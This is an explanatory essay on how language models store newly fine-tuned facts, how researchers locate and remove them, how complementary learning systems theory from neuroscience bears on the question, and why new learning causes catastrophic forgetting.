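# Where new knowledge is stored in a neural network, and what that means for removing it

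## What does it mean to say that a network stores a fact somewhere?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers by feeding the network examples, measuring the error in its output, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights, trained to predict how a text continues. Such a model can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", although nobody entered that fact into a table. The model learned the fact through training, which changes only the weights, so the fact must be stored in the weights somehow. Researchers have spent years trying to find out which ones.

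The answer matters to anyone who wants to correct an outdated fact in a model or remove private or dangerous information from it. If a fact were stored in a few known weights, an engineer could change those and leave the rest alone. Where a fact is stored might also affect how well the model can use it and how long it lasts.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, give the example of a model that learns the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo" through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In their experiment, they paired twenty invented people with twenty cities and fine-tuned OLMo-7b, a model with seven billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model ranked the right city about tenth out of twenty on average, no better than guessing. After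 eight passes over the data, it ranked the right city first.

### The parts of a language model

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in OLMo-7b. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP or FFN. Attention moves information only from earlier token positions to later ones. Without it, the last position in "John Doe lives in" could receive no information about John Doe. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately.

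Neither part replaces the vector that comes in. Each adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this, for one token position, as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ is what attention adds and mₗ is what the feed-forward layer adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever layer 3 writes into it may still be there for layer 30 to read. The numbers in the sum are activations. The model computes them afresh for each text, whereas the weights stay as they are until someone trains the model again.

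Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. The best-known account of what those weights do comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. A feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function f between them. Geva and colleagues read each row of the first matrix as a key kᵢ and the matching row of the second as a value vᵢ, so that the output for an input x is

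FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The key measures how well the input fits some pattern, and the better the fit, the more of the value the layer adds to the running sum. To identify the patterns, Geva and colleagues picked 160 keys at random from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, and collected the 25 snippets of training text that triggered each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows.

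In this picture, fine-tuning could make some keys respond to "John Doe" and their values promote "Tokyo". But a layer combines many values to make a prediction, rather than keeping one slot per fact. A typical input triggered hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. Keys and values also matched only loosely. Even in the upper layers, a value's top predicted word was the word that followed its key's strongest trigger at most 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance but still rare. Later work such as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from this description of the layer.

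Fine-tuning can leave the original matrices unchanged. With low-rank adapters, or LoRA, an engineer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A beside it, so that the layer computes with W + BA instead of W. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries; at rank 8, B and A together have 65,536. The rank is the number of independent input directions the adapter can respond to. If an input has no component along those directions, the adapter adds nothing. Feng and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning often produces low-rank changes too. The change that encodes John Doe's city therefore has an effect only when other parts of the model supply the right input to it. An adapter at least has an obvious location, and as long as it is kept separate from W, switching it off restores the original model exactly.

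### What can become of the fact

The simplest sign of learning is recall. Given "John Doe lives in", the model continues with "Tokyo". But recall depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model on invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model gave the right capital 99.5% of the time in that form but 0.0% of the time after "- Capital of X:", and training it four times as long did not help. Another copy received the same training on the capitals, but had earlier been trained on other facts in five different wordings. It scored 97.7% on the list form, which neither copy had seen. Jang and colleagues also raised the first model's accuracy on the list form from zero to 96.3% without further training, by replacing its internal state just before the answer with the state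 from the wording that worked. A model that fails to name John Doe's city may therefore still have the fact in its weights.

Three outcomes matter besides recall. One is generalization, which is whether the model can reason with the fact. Feng and colleagues test this with the prompt "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". The correct continuation, "Japanese", isn't in the fine-tuning data, so the model has to combine the new fact with something it learned before fine-tuning.

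Another is whether the fact survives later training, for example whether the model still answers "Tokyo" after being fine-tuned on medical texts. If it does not, the cause may be interference, which is damage from learning something else in the same weights, but a wrong answer is poor evidence of what the weights hold. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) examines a model that, before any fine-tuning, got 54 of 422 old facts wrong. For 47 of those, it already ranked the correct answer above all other candidate answers, but ranked some continuation that was not an answer even higher. Fine-tuning on new facts at first moved the correct answer to the top for some of the 47, so recall of old facts rose before it collapsed. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) likewise interprets forgetting as losing access to a fact rather than losing the fact itself,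 though it acknowledges that its evidence is indirect.

The last outcome is whether an engineer can remove the fact, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the sentence about John Doe but is otherwise unchanged.

### Four meanings of "where"

Somebody who asks where in the model John Doe's city went could mean any of four things.

They could mean the weights that changed. Finding these takes only subtraction, weights after minus weights before. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* does it for all 112 matrices in the layers of a small model, four for attention and three for the feed-forward part in each of 16 layers. The trouble is that ordinary fine-tuning changes practically everything a little. Nor does the size of a change show how much the model learned from it. Training for 24 steps on one repeated sentence moves the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, according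 to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*

They could mean the weight changes that the answer depends on. A change is necessary if undoing it makes the answer "Tokyo" disappear, and sufficient if making that change alone in the original model produces "Tokyo". Fine-tuning changes every component, but only some of the changes matter for drawing the right conclusion, and Feng and colleagues build their account on this distinction.

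People who say a network stores a fact somewhere could mean the activations from which the fact can be read. While the model processes "John Doe", a simple classifier trained on the running sum may be able to pick out "Tokyo". This shows where the information is present during processing, which may be far from the weights that produced it, since attention copies information from one position to another. The model may also not use the information there.

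Saying that a network stores a fact in certain weights could also mean that changing those weights changes the answer. If an engineer changes one matrix and the model then places John Doe in Paris, the edit shows that the matrix can control the answer, but not that the matrix stored the original answer.

An invented example shows how much these answers can differ. Suppose that fine-tuning slightly changes all 32 layers of a model, but only the changes in layers 6 and 9 link "John Doe" to "Tokyo", and either is enough by itself. From layer 6 on, "Tokyo" is readable at the position of "Doe". In layer 20, attention copies it to the last position, where it is readable too. An engineer then rewrites the feed-forward weights of layer 15 so that they add a strong push toward "Paris" whenever John Doe comes up. The weights that changed during fine-tuning are in every layer. The sufficient changes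 are in layers 6 and 9, and neither is necessary. The readable activations run from layer 6 to the top. The effective intervention is in layer 15, where nothing about Tokyo was stored. All four are correct answers to where the fact is, but they have different implications for removing it. Resetting layer 6 alone would not remove the link to Tokyo, because the change in layer 9 is enough to maintain it. The edit in layer 15 changes the model's answer but leaves the link intact in layers 6 and 9.

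### How researchers look for the place

Activation patching, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), overwrites activations during a run. It starts with two prompts that differ only in the point of interest. Suppose the model has also learned that Jane Roe lives in Paris. The researcher runs "John Doe lives in" and saves the activations, then runs "Jane Roe lives in" while overwriting one chosen activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer changes from Paris to Tokyo, that activation was sufficient to restore the fact about John. Copying from Jane's run into John's tests whether the activation was necessary, by checking if replacing it breaks the fact. When two components must work together, only the breaking test finds them, because restoring one is not enough. When either component can produce the answer alone, only the restoring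 test finds them, because breaking one leaves the other working. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found this kind of redundancy for most of the facts they examined, with more than one set of layers able to produce the answer.

Causal tracing is the variant of patching that Meng and colleagues made famous, although some papers use the name for patching in general. It needs only one prompt and three runs. In the clean run, the model answers normally. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "John Doe", which spoils the answer. In the third run, the researcher keeps the noise but restores the clean activation at one layer and one position. The score for that activation is the probability of "Tokyo" with the restoration minus the probability without it. With slightly less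 noise, a model can sometimes recover the answer without any restoration.

Both methods have the same weakness when used to study weights. A restored activation at layer 15 includes everything that layers 1 to 14 added to the sum, so a high score does not show that layer 15 itself contributed anything. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) removes a different problem, the mismatch between two prompts, by patching between two differently trained models that process the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends trusting patching most when other interventions support the same conclusion, such as when destroying the same component also destroys the behavior.

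Resetting changes the weights themselves. The researcher fine-tunes the whole model on the John Doe sentence, restores the original weights in some of the layers, and checks what the model can still do. A finer version in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* removes only the strongest direction of each matrix's change and compares the result with removing a random direction. Freezing, by contrast, keeps the chosen layers from changing during training. Feng and colleagues tried both and explain that resetting shows where ordinary fine-tuning puts a fact, while freezing shows where a fact could go. In their experiments, resetting the early layers after training badly hurt recall, but freezing the same layers beforehand did not hurt it at all, because training used other layers instead. However, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model with all but its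 attention weights frozen learned almost no new facts.

Grafting runs the other way. It starts from the original model and transplants selected weights from the fine-tuned one:

grafted weights = original + mask × (fine-tuned − original)

The mask is 1 for the weights to transplant and 0 elsewhere. Feng and colleagues score each component by how much the right answer's log-probability rises when only that component receives its new weights. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) vary the mask from token to token, so that the model can use fine-tuned weights while it processes "John Doe" and original weights for the rest of the sentence. Unlike patching, this leaves the earlier contents of the running sum in place. Grafting only a few parts tests whether they are enough to recall the fact, and grafting everything else tests whether the model can recall it without them.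 However, grafted models sometimes put most of their probability on words like "the", so Nief and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is among the model's top five. They also tried only a fraction of the possible combinations, on fairly small models and mostly on artificial facts.

### Editing, unlearning, suppression and erasure

Knowledge editing makes a small, targeted change to a model's weights to try to replace one fact with another, for example by changing Tokyo to Paris. Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain data (the forget set), while keeping the influence of other data (the retain set). Here the forget set is the sentence about John Doe, and the retain set would include whatever else the model learned about Tokyo and about other people named John.

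When a model no longer names John Doe's city, the knowledge may have been erased from its weights, or only suppressed, meaning that the weights still hold it but the model doesn't state it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows how suppression works in a very small network. A usable signal for the hidden feature remained, but below the threshold at which the output unit switches on, and restoring a single number partly exposed the feature. The paper leaves open whether language models hide knowledge in the same way. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests for suppression in image classifiers by restoring the internal features that belonged to the forgotten class. If the correct label comes back, the unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge.

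Researchers define erasure differently. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, includes an intermediate state in which knowledge is weaker but still partly recoverable. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased once no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning may still revive some of it. By that standard, John Doe's city could count as erased while the weights still held most of what produces it. The relearning test is stricter. Researchers briefly retrain the unlearned model and measure how much of the removed knowledge returns, and how fast. The evidence is strongest when the retraining data never mention the fact, because the answer must then have come from what the weights already held. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports this kind of return in supposedly cleaned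 networks, whose weights drifted back toward their original encoding.

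## Why might a brain keep new memories apart from old knowledge?

In the 1950s, surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus and the tissue around it from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. The hippocampus is a small, curved structure deep inside the temporal lobe. After the operation, HM could still speak, reason and remember his distant past. But he could barely form new memories of events, and he had lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation. It would be hard to explain why HM lost recent memories but kept older ones if the brain stored all its memories in one place.

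The best-known explanation is complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. The theory is about the brains of mammals, but much of the argument for it comes from small artificial neural networks.

### A fast store and a slow store

According to the theory, the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, stores knowledge in the same connections it uses to perceive, read and reason. Each experience changes those connections too little for the brain to recall that event later, but many similar experiences add up to a skill or a known fact. So someone who hears only once that a colleague has moved to Lisbon needs another way to remember it.

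The hippocampus gives the brain a separate place to store new memories. During an event, it receives a compressed version of the activity in the neocortex, and the connections among its active neurons grow stronger. Later, a fragment of the pattern is enough to reactivate the rest, and connections back to the neocortex roughly re-create the original activity there. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of a person who once met a lion at a watering hole. Seeing the watering hole again brings back the memory of the lion.

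The hippocampus keeps such memories apart by using very few neurons for each. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 0.5 to 1% of neurons are active at one time in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that does most of the separating. In high-level sensory areas of the neocortex, the share is around 7 to 10% or more. If two memories each use a random 1% of the neurons, then on average only 1% of the neurons in one memory also belong to the other, compared with 10% if each memory uses a random 10%.

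Real events often resemble each other, which makes them harder to keep apart than random patterns. Neurons that respond to combinations of features help by reducing the overlap. Suppose one event has features A, B and C, and another has A, B and D, so they share two of their three features. Neurons that each detect a pair of features would represent the first event as AB, AC and BC, and the second as AB, AD and BD. The two events now share only one of their three pairs.

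The two stores interact through replay. When the hippocampus reactivates a memory during recall, rest or sleep, the neocortex trains on it a little more, in between other experiences. After enough replays, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus, and this slow transfer is called consolidation. In 1995, the direct evidence for replay came from recordings of 50 to 100 neurons at a time in rats. Neurons that had fired together while a rat explored a new place tended to fire together again when it slept afterwards, but had not done so when it slept beforehand. Kumaran and colleagues later added that replay runs about twenty times faster than the original experience, and that rats consolidate less when experimenters disrupt the bursts of activity in which replay occurs.

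### The evidence from amnesia

In three animal studies that McClelland and colleagues reviewed in 1995, animals without a hippocampus did better on an older memory than on a newer one. This conflicts with a simpler possible explanation of HM's case, in which the brain makes two copies of every memory at the outset, one in the hippocampus that fades quickly and one elsewhere that lasts, with no transfer between them. Losing the hippocampus would then matter little for old memories, because the hippocampal copy would have faded anyway. But an animal without a hippocampus should then never do better on the older memory.

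In one experiment, Kim and Fanselow gave rats 15 pairings of a tone with a shock in an unfamiliar enclosure. They destroyed the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later, and after a week of recovery put the rats back in the enclosure. Rats that had the operation after one day showed hardly any fear of the enclosure, and the longer the delay, the more fear the rats showed. The same rats did not lose their fear of the tone, so the hippocampus mattered only for some kinds of memory.

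The result in monkeys was noisier. Zola-Morgan and Squire taught monkeys which object to pick in each of 100 pairs, then removed the hippocampus and some of the surrounding cortex. The monkeys scored just over 60% on pairs they had learned about a week before the operation and about 70% on pairs from 11 weeks before. Guessing would give 50%. Monkeys with an intact hippocampus showed ordinary forgetting, scoring about 80% on recent pairs and about 70% on old ones. In people the process can take much longer. In some severe cases, amnesia reaches back 15 years or more.

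McClelland and colleagues condensed this into a small model. A hippocampal trace of strength S_h fades at a constant rate, and a neocortical trace of strength S_c grows for as long as there is something left to replay:

S_h(t) = S_h(0) · e^(−D_h·t)

change in S_c per day = C · S_h · (1 − S_c) − D_c · S_c

D_h and D_c are the rates at which the two traces decay. C combines how often the hippocampus replays the memory with how much the neocortex learns each time. The fitted values imply that a rat's hippocampal memory of what another rat had eaten lost half its strength in under three days. The same loss took two weeks for memories of the shocks and almost two years for people's memories of television shows that had run for a single season. Each fit has five adjustable numbers and only a handful of data points, so the fits are weak evidence for the theory. But they show that, if the theory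 is right, much of the content of memories that fade quickly may never reach the neocortex.

### Teaching a network about penguins

This leaves open why the neocortex learns so slowly. If it learned faster, there would be less need for a hippocampus. McClelland and colleagues looked for the reason in a small network, designed by the psychologist David Rumelhart, that learns facts about plants and animals. The network has one input unit for each concept and one for each of four relations. Given "robin" and "can", it should switch on the output units for "grow", "move" and "fly". Between the input and output units, eight units represent each concept as a pattern of activity.

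The network went through all the facts 500 times, mixed together, and its weights changed slightly after every fact. Early on, the patterns were haphazard, and oak's was closer to canary's than to pine's. By the end, the two birds had similar patterns, as did the two trees, although nobody had programmed the network to group them.

This overlap lets the network generalize. McClelland and colleagues later taught the network what kind of thing a sparrow is, and nothing else about it, while continuing to train it on the old facts. The network formed a pattern for the sparrow similar to those for the robin and the canary, and could then answer questions about what a sparrow can do. It had combined a new fact with older ones, much as a language model must do to work out which language people speak in John Doe's city.

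McClelland and colleagues then taught the network about the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. They used two methods with the same learning rate. In focused learning, they trained the network only on the penguin facts, over and over. In interleaved learning, they added the penguin facts to the full set and continued training on everything.

The network learned about the penguin much faster with focused learning, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since a penguin can do everything a fish can, but its answers about birds became much worse. Interleaved learning took longer, and the network learned less from each presentation of the penguin, but it eventually learned the penguin just as well, with hardly any damage to its other knowledge.

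The network uses the same weights to turn every bird-like pattern into "fly". Focused training on the penguin pushes those weights toward the penguin's answer, and nothing pushes them back. If robins and canaries keep appearing in the training, the network's errors on them push the weights back until it finds a pattern for the penguin that is different enough from theirs. In extreme cases, focused training wipes out almost everything the network learned before, which psychologists call catastrophic interference.

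There is also a statistical reason to learn slowly. Consider a rule that makes a weight track how often two units are active together. After each experience it changes the weight w by

Δw = ε · (a₁a₂ − w)

where a₁ and a₂ are the activities of the two units and ε is the learning rate. With ε = 1, the weight reflects only the latest experience. With a smaller ε it becomes a running average over many experiences, and so a better estimate of how the world usually is.

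Making the patterns sparser would reduce the interference, because penguins and robins would share fewer units. But the network would also generalize less from robins to sparrows. According to the theory, the brain avoids this trade-off by using sparse patterns in some places and overlapping patterns in others.

### New facts that fit old knowledge

The most serious challenge to the original theory also came from experiments on rats. Over several weeks, Tse and colleagues taught rats where in an arena to dig for each of six flavors of food. They then introduced two new flavors in a single session, each buried close to one of the old places. Two days later, they removed the hippocampus from half of the rats. These rats remembered where the new flavors were as well as the intact rats did, so the neocortex must have stored the new memories by the time of the surgery. In an unfamiliar arena,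 even intact rats learned as slowly as they had at first.

McClelland (2013) returned to the penguin network in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems Theory*. He compared the penguin with a cardinal, which had the properties of an ordinary bird, and a trout, which had those of an ordinary fish, and taught the network each one without interleaving. *Integration of new information in memory* (McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen, 2020) reviews the results. The network learned the cardinal and the trout quickly and with very little interference, while the penguin took longer and caused far more interference. Nothing in the network's earlier training had linked the name "cardinal" to birds, so it was learning an arbitrary link, as the rats were, but it already had a representation of birds.

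The difference depends on which weights have to change. Each new animal has its own input unit, and the weights leading out of that unit affect no other animal. For the cardinal, every training fact pushed these weights toward a bird-like pattern, and the error was gone before the weights shared by all the animals had changed much. For the penguin, one fact pushed toward the birds and the other toward the fish. These changes partly canceled, and the remaining error kept changing the shared weights. Kumaran and colleagues add that the weights changed more for new facts that fit than for those that didn't, even though the learning rate was the same. In this network, larger changes did less damage, apparently because they were mostly to weights that the other animals didn't use.

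The 2020 paper shows that one new item can be partly easy and partly hard to learn. It uses a simpler, linear network and an invented "sparrowhawk", small like the sparrow and fierce like the hawk. The facts in the training data break down mathematically into dimensions, such as one for what animals have in common and one for how birds differ from fish. The network learns each dimension along an S-shaped curve:

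a(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) + s/a(0) − 1)

Here s is the strength of the dimension in the data, a(0) is how much of it the network has learned at the start, and τ sets the time scale. The network gets halfway to learning the dimension after a time of (τ/2s) · ln(s/a(0) − 1), which is short if the dimension is strong or the network has already learned part of it. The network therefore quickly learned that the sparrowhawk was an animal and a bird. To tell it apart from the sparrow and the hawk, the network needed a new dimension that started near zero. Even with full interleaving, it learned that dimension late, and until then its answers for the three birds were a compromise. But the interleaving could concentrate on the other birds, because the sparrowhawk shared nothing with the trees and flowers.

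After these results, Kumaran and colleagues now say that how fast the neocortex learns depends on what it has already learned, and no longer describe it as slow in general. In their view, only information that conflicts with existing knowledge needs slow, interleaved learning. The hippocampus has a role even when the information fits, since Tse's rats could not learn any further flavors without a hippocampus. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a few minutes with an intact hippocampus may be enough for many replays.

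### How separate are the two stores?

People who study the pairs A–B and B–C can soon link A with C. The hippocampus helps them do this, though a store that kept every event strictly apart should not be able to. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the memories stay separate but interact during recall. Seeing A reactivates the memory of A–B, and the B in that memory then reactivates B–C. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (Singh and Schapiro, 2026) reviews a different proposal, a model called C-HORSE. It divides the hippocampus into a pathway that learns single episodes quickly and keeps them apart, and another that learns more gradually, with less separation, and picks up regularities across episodes. If C-HORSE is right, there is still a trade-off between keeping memories apart and finding what they have in common, but the two functions are not divided neatly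 between the hippocampus and the neocortex.

Brain imaging gives the two-store picture mixed support. *Direct neural evidence for the contrastive roles of the complementary learning systems* found that adults who had learned new words in their native language used both the hippocampus and the language areas to name the new items. Faster naming was associated with more activity in the language areas and less in regions for episodic memory, which is memory for particular events. But *Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures in the hippocampus* reports that the neocortex also widely separated related memories, although the theory suggests they should overlap there. The paper suggests that overlap may need more time or experience than the experiment allowed.

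Not every memory has to leave the hippocampus. Multiple trace theory, a rival account, holds that recalling a memory creates more traces of it there. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* presents a model in which limits on the transfer leave some memories dependent on the hippocampus for life. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue that incomplete transfer can be useful. An animal needs to remember a safe route to one water source, but it also needs to learn which features of a landscape indicate water in general. Many details of the route are specific to that place and would mislead the animal elsewhere. In Sun and colleagues' model, the neocortex learns a memory only to the extent that this helps generalization. In the 1995 theory, odd details are also lost, but this happens because they fade before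 the neocortex has learned them.

### What the theory predicts

A new, arbitrary fact should start out in a separate, fast-learning store and only later spread into connections that it shares with related knowledge. While it is in the fast store, recall should be good after very little exposure, and other new facts should do it little harm, though it will fade without replay. Combining it with other knowledge should take additional retrieval. The fact should also be easy to remove at this stage, as it was in the rats that lost their hippocampus a day after learning.

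Once the slow store has gradually learned a fact, the brain should be able to generalize from it and retain it even if the fast store is lost. Removing the fact should then be harder, because the weights that hold it also hold what the brain knows about similar things.

Focused training on the penguin, by contrast, puts a fact straight into the slow store without rehearsing old knowledge. The theory predicts that the network will learn the fact quickly but damage its knowledge of related facts, unless the new fact fits existing knowledge so well that the shared weights hardly need to change.

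### Does this carry over to language models?

A language model can use new information without any change to its weights. If "John Doe lives in Tokyo" is in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, it can answer questions about him immediately. Software can also copy relevant passages into the context window from a retrieval store, which is a searchable collection of documents. Like the fast store, the context window and the retrieval store take in a fact in one step and keep it apart from the rest of what the model knows.

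A network's weights resemble the slow store. The 2020 paper attributes the success of deep networks to interleaved learning on a massive scale, sometimes over hundreds of millions of experiences. Fine-tuning a model on only a few new sentences is therefore close to the focused penguin training.

Generalization complicates the comparison. In the 1995 theory, it is mainly the strength of the slow store, so one might expect a fact to be more useful in the weights than in the context window. Lampinen, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, explored this question with other colleagues in two 2025 papers. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* is a controlled comparison of the two routes. *Latent learning* relates them to the brain and suggests an advantage for the fast store. Its title comes from old experiments in which rats exploring a maze picked up information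 that they had no use for at the time but might need later. The paper proposes that episodic memory allows such flexible reuse of past experience, whereas learning in the neocortex may stay more closely tied to the task or format of the original experience.

A fact stored in the weights may be tied to the format in which the model learned it. Training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" gives a model practice in producing "Tokyo" after the name, but not in producing the name when someone asks who lives in Tokyo. When the sentence is in the context window, the model can use either half through attention. Jang and colleagues' results with invented capitals also fit this account, although earlier practice with varied wordings made those facts less dependent on their format. How closely a fact in the weights is tied to its format therefore depends on what else the model has learned.

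The original theory conflicts with this less than it may seem to. McClelland and colleagues noted in 1995 that people with amnesia can often use what they slowly learn only in the task where they learned it. They attributed this limit to learning directly in the connections active during that task. "Generalization" seems to cover two abilities here. One is finding what many experiences have in common, which takes slow learning with overlapping codes. The other is using a single experience in a way nobody foresaw, which may be easier if the experience is still available whole.

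In other respects a language model is a poor match for the brain the theory describes. Nothing replays the context window into the weights, so once the text is gone, the model is as it was before, unless an engineer trains it on that text. The hippocampus is also a second network that stores an event by changing its own connections, while a model reads its context with the same weights it uses for everything else. How a model interprets a sentence about John Doe therefore depends on those weights, its slow store, from the start.

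A model's weights have no built-in learning speed, because engineers choose the learning rate. Engineers can also mix old data into fine-tuning, which makes it interleaved learning. Or they can put the new knowledge into an adapter, which is closer to having a second store.

The revised theory suggests that John Doe's city should be easy to add. A model already knows that people live in cities and that Tokyo is a city, so he is more like the cardinal than the penguin. But the cardinal had its own input unit, while the model also uses the tokens "John" and "Doe" for many other people. It has to build a distinct pattern for this John Doe before it can attach a city to him without affecting the others.

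The match is closest for removal, at least in the fast store. Deleting the sentence from a retrieval store removes that copy completely but doesn't change the weights, so anything the model learned by training on the sentence remains.

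## Why does learning something new damage what was known before?

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to do simple sums. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reviews their experiment and the research that followed. The network first learned the 17 sums that add 1 to a number from 1 to 9, in either order. Once it knew them all, McCloskey and Cohen trained it only on the 17 sums that add 2. Within five rounds, it got only 20% of the old sums right. After five more rounds it got 1% right, and after 15 rounds in total it got none right.

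People also forget old things when they learn new ones, but usually more gradually than networks do. Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers lost the old pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen later gave a network a similar task, it lost the old pairs abruptly. They called this catastrophic interference, and many later papers call it catastrophic forgetting.

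Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognize them. The networks rapidly forgot even well-learned items. More training did not reliably make them better at telling studied items from new ones, and sometimes made them worse.

As with the penguin, the network forgot because it was trained on one thing at a time in weights that everything shares. French argued that the damage depends on how much the network's internal patterns for old and new items overlap. He reduced the overlap by boosting the most active units for each item and damping the rest. The network then forgot much less, as long as it did not have too many items to learn, but the sparse patterns again made it generalize less well.

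Fine-tuning a language model on new facts damages old ones, even though the model has already trained on a vast sample of text. An early result might suggest that this prior training would protect the old facts. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared if a network had first trained on a random sample from the same, highly regular domain. New items then fitted in easily, as the cardinal did.

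### Why overlap does the damage

A very simple kind of memory is enough to show why. The following derivation comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Guy Kaplan and colleagues. Each subject x, such as Milan, has a key kₓ, the vector that the model computes for it. Each possible answer y, such as Italy, has a vector u_y. The memory is a single matrix that adds up all the stored facts:

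W = Σ uₐ kₓᵀ

where a is the right answer for subject x. To look up a subject, the model multiplies W by its key and compares the result with every answer vector:

score of y for x = u_yᵀ W kₓ

The network gives the answer with the highest score. If all the keys were at right angles to each other, only the fact about Milan would affect the scores for Milan. Real keys overlap, so other facts also affect those scores a little.

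Suppose the model now trains on a new fact. The usual training loss raises the score of the right answer and lowers every answer's score in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. With a learning rate of η, one step changes the matrix by

ΔW = η (uₐ − ū) k_newᵀ

where ū is the average of all answer vectors, weighted by those probabilities. As the model becomes sure of the new fact, ū approaches uₐ and the changes shrink to nothing. For an old subject, the same step has this effect:

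change in score of y = η · u_yᵀ(uₐ − ū) · (k_newᵀ k_old)

The new answer determines which scores go up or down. The last factor, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of that change applies to a particular old subject.

For example, suppose the model scores Italy 1.0 and Greece 0.4 for Milan. It then learns that Bergadena, an invented town, is in Greece. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore ū and let the new fact push toward Greece with a strength of 1. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises to 1.1, and the model puts Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, it rises only to 0.5, and Milan stays in Italy. The model still places Milan in Italy as long as the overlap is below 0.6, which was Italy's original lead over Greece.

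With many new facts, the pushes go in different directions and partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the chance of forgetting an old fact falls as this ratio rises:

m / (η √(S/d)), with S = M × (average squared overlap)

Here m is the old fact's margin, M is the number of new facts, and d is the length of the vectors. A hundred times as many new facts would disturb an old fact about ten times as much. Increasing the overlap tenfold would have the same effect. The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed during fine-tuning and that no two new facts have the same answer. Neither assumption holds in practice, so the formula is better at predicting which facts will be damaged most than how many a model will lose.

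### Testing this on language models

Kaplan and colleagues tested the idea mainly on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was always right and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

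At first the model mostly learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. As it went on to learn the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown facts, it stayed at about 96%, so the damage came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning as such. They also repeated the training with only some of the weights free to change:

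| Weights trained | New facts learned | Old facts in the training data | Old facts not in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, without new facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training attention added almost no new facts, so there was little to interfere with the old ones, and the result doesn't show that changes to attention are harmless. Training only the matrices that read a feed-forward layer's input gave a result in between, with 24% of the new facts learned and 88% of the old ones intact. In these tests, the damage depended on how much the model learned, whichever weights were trained. Kaplan and colleagues also report that training all the attention weights in larger models still caused forgetting, and that they had to train only a single attention matrix to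 prevent it.

The larger models, with seven and eight billion weights, lost 11 to 12 points on facts they had reliably got right and 18 to 19 points on facts they had got right only some of the time. The formula predicts this difference if the facts with less reliable answers have smaller margins.

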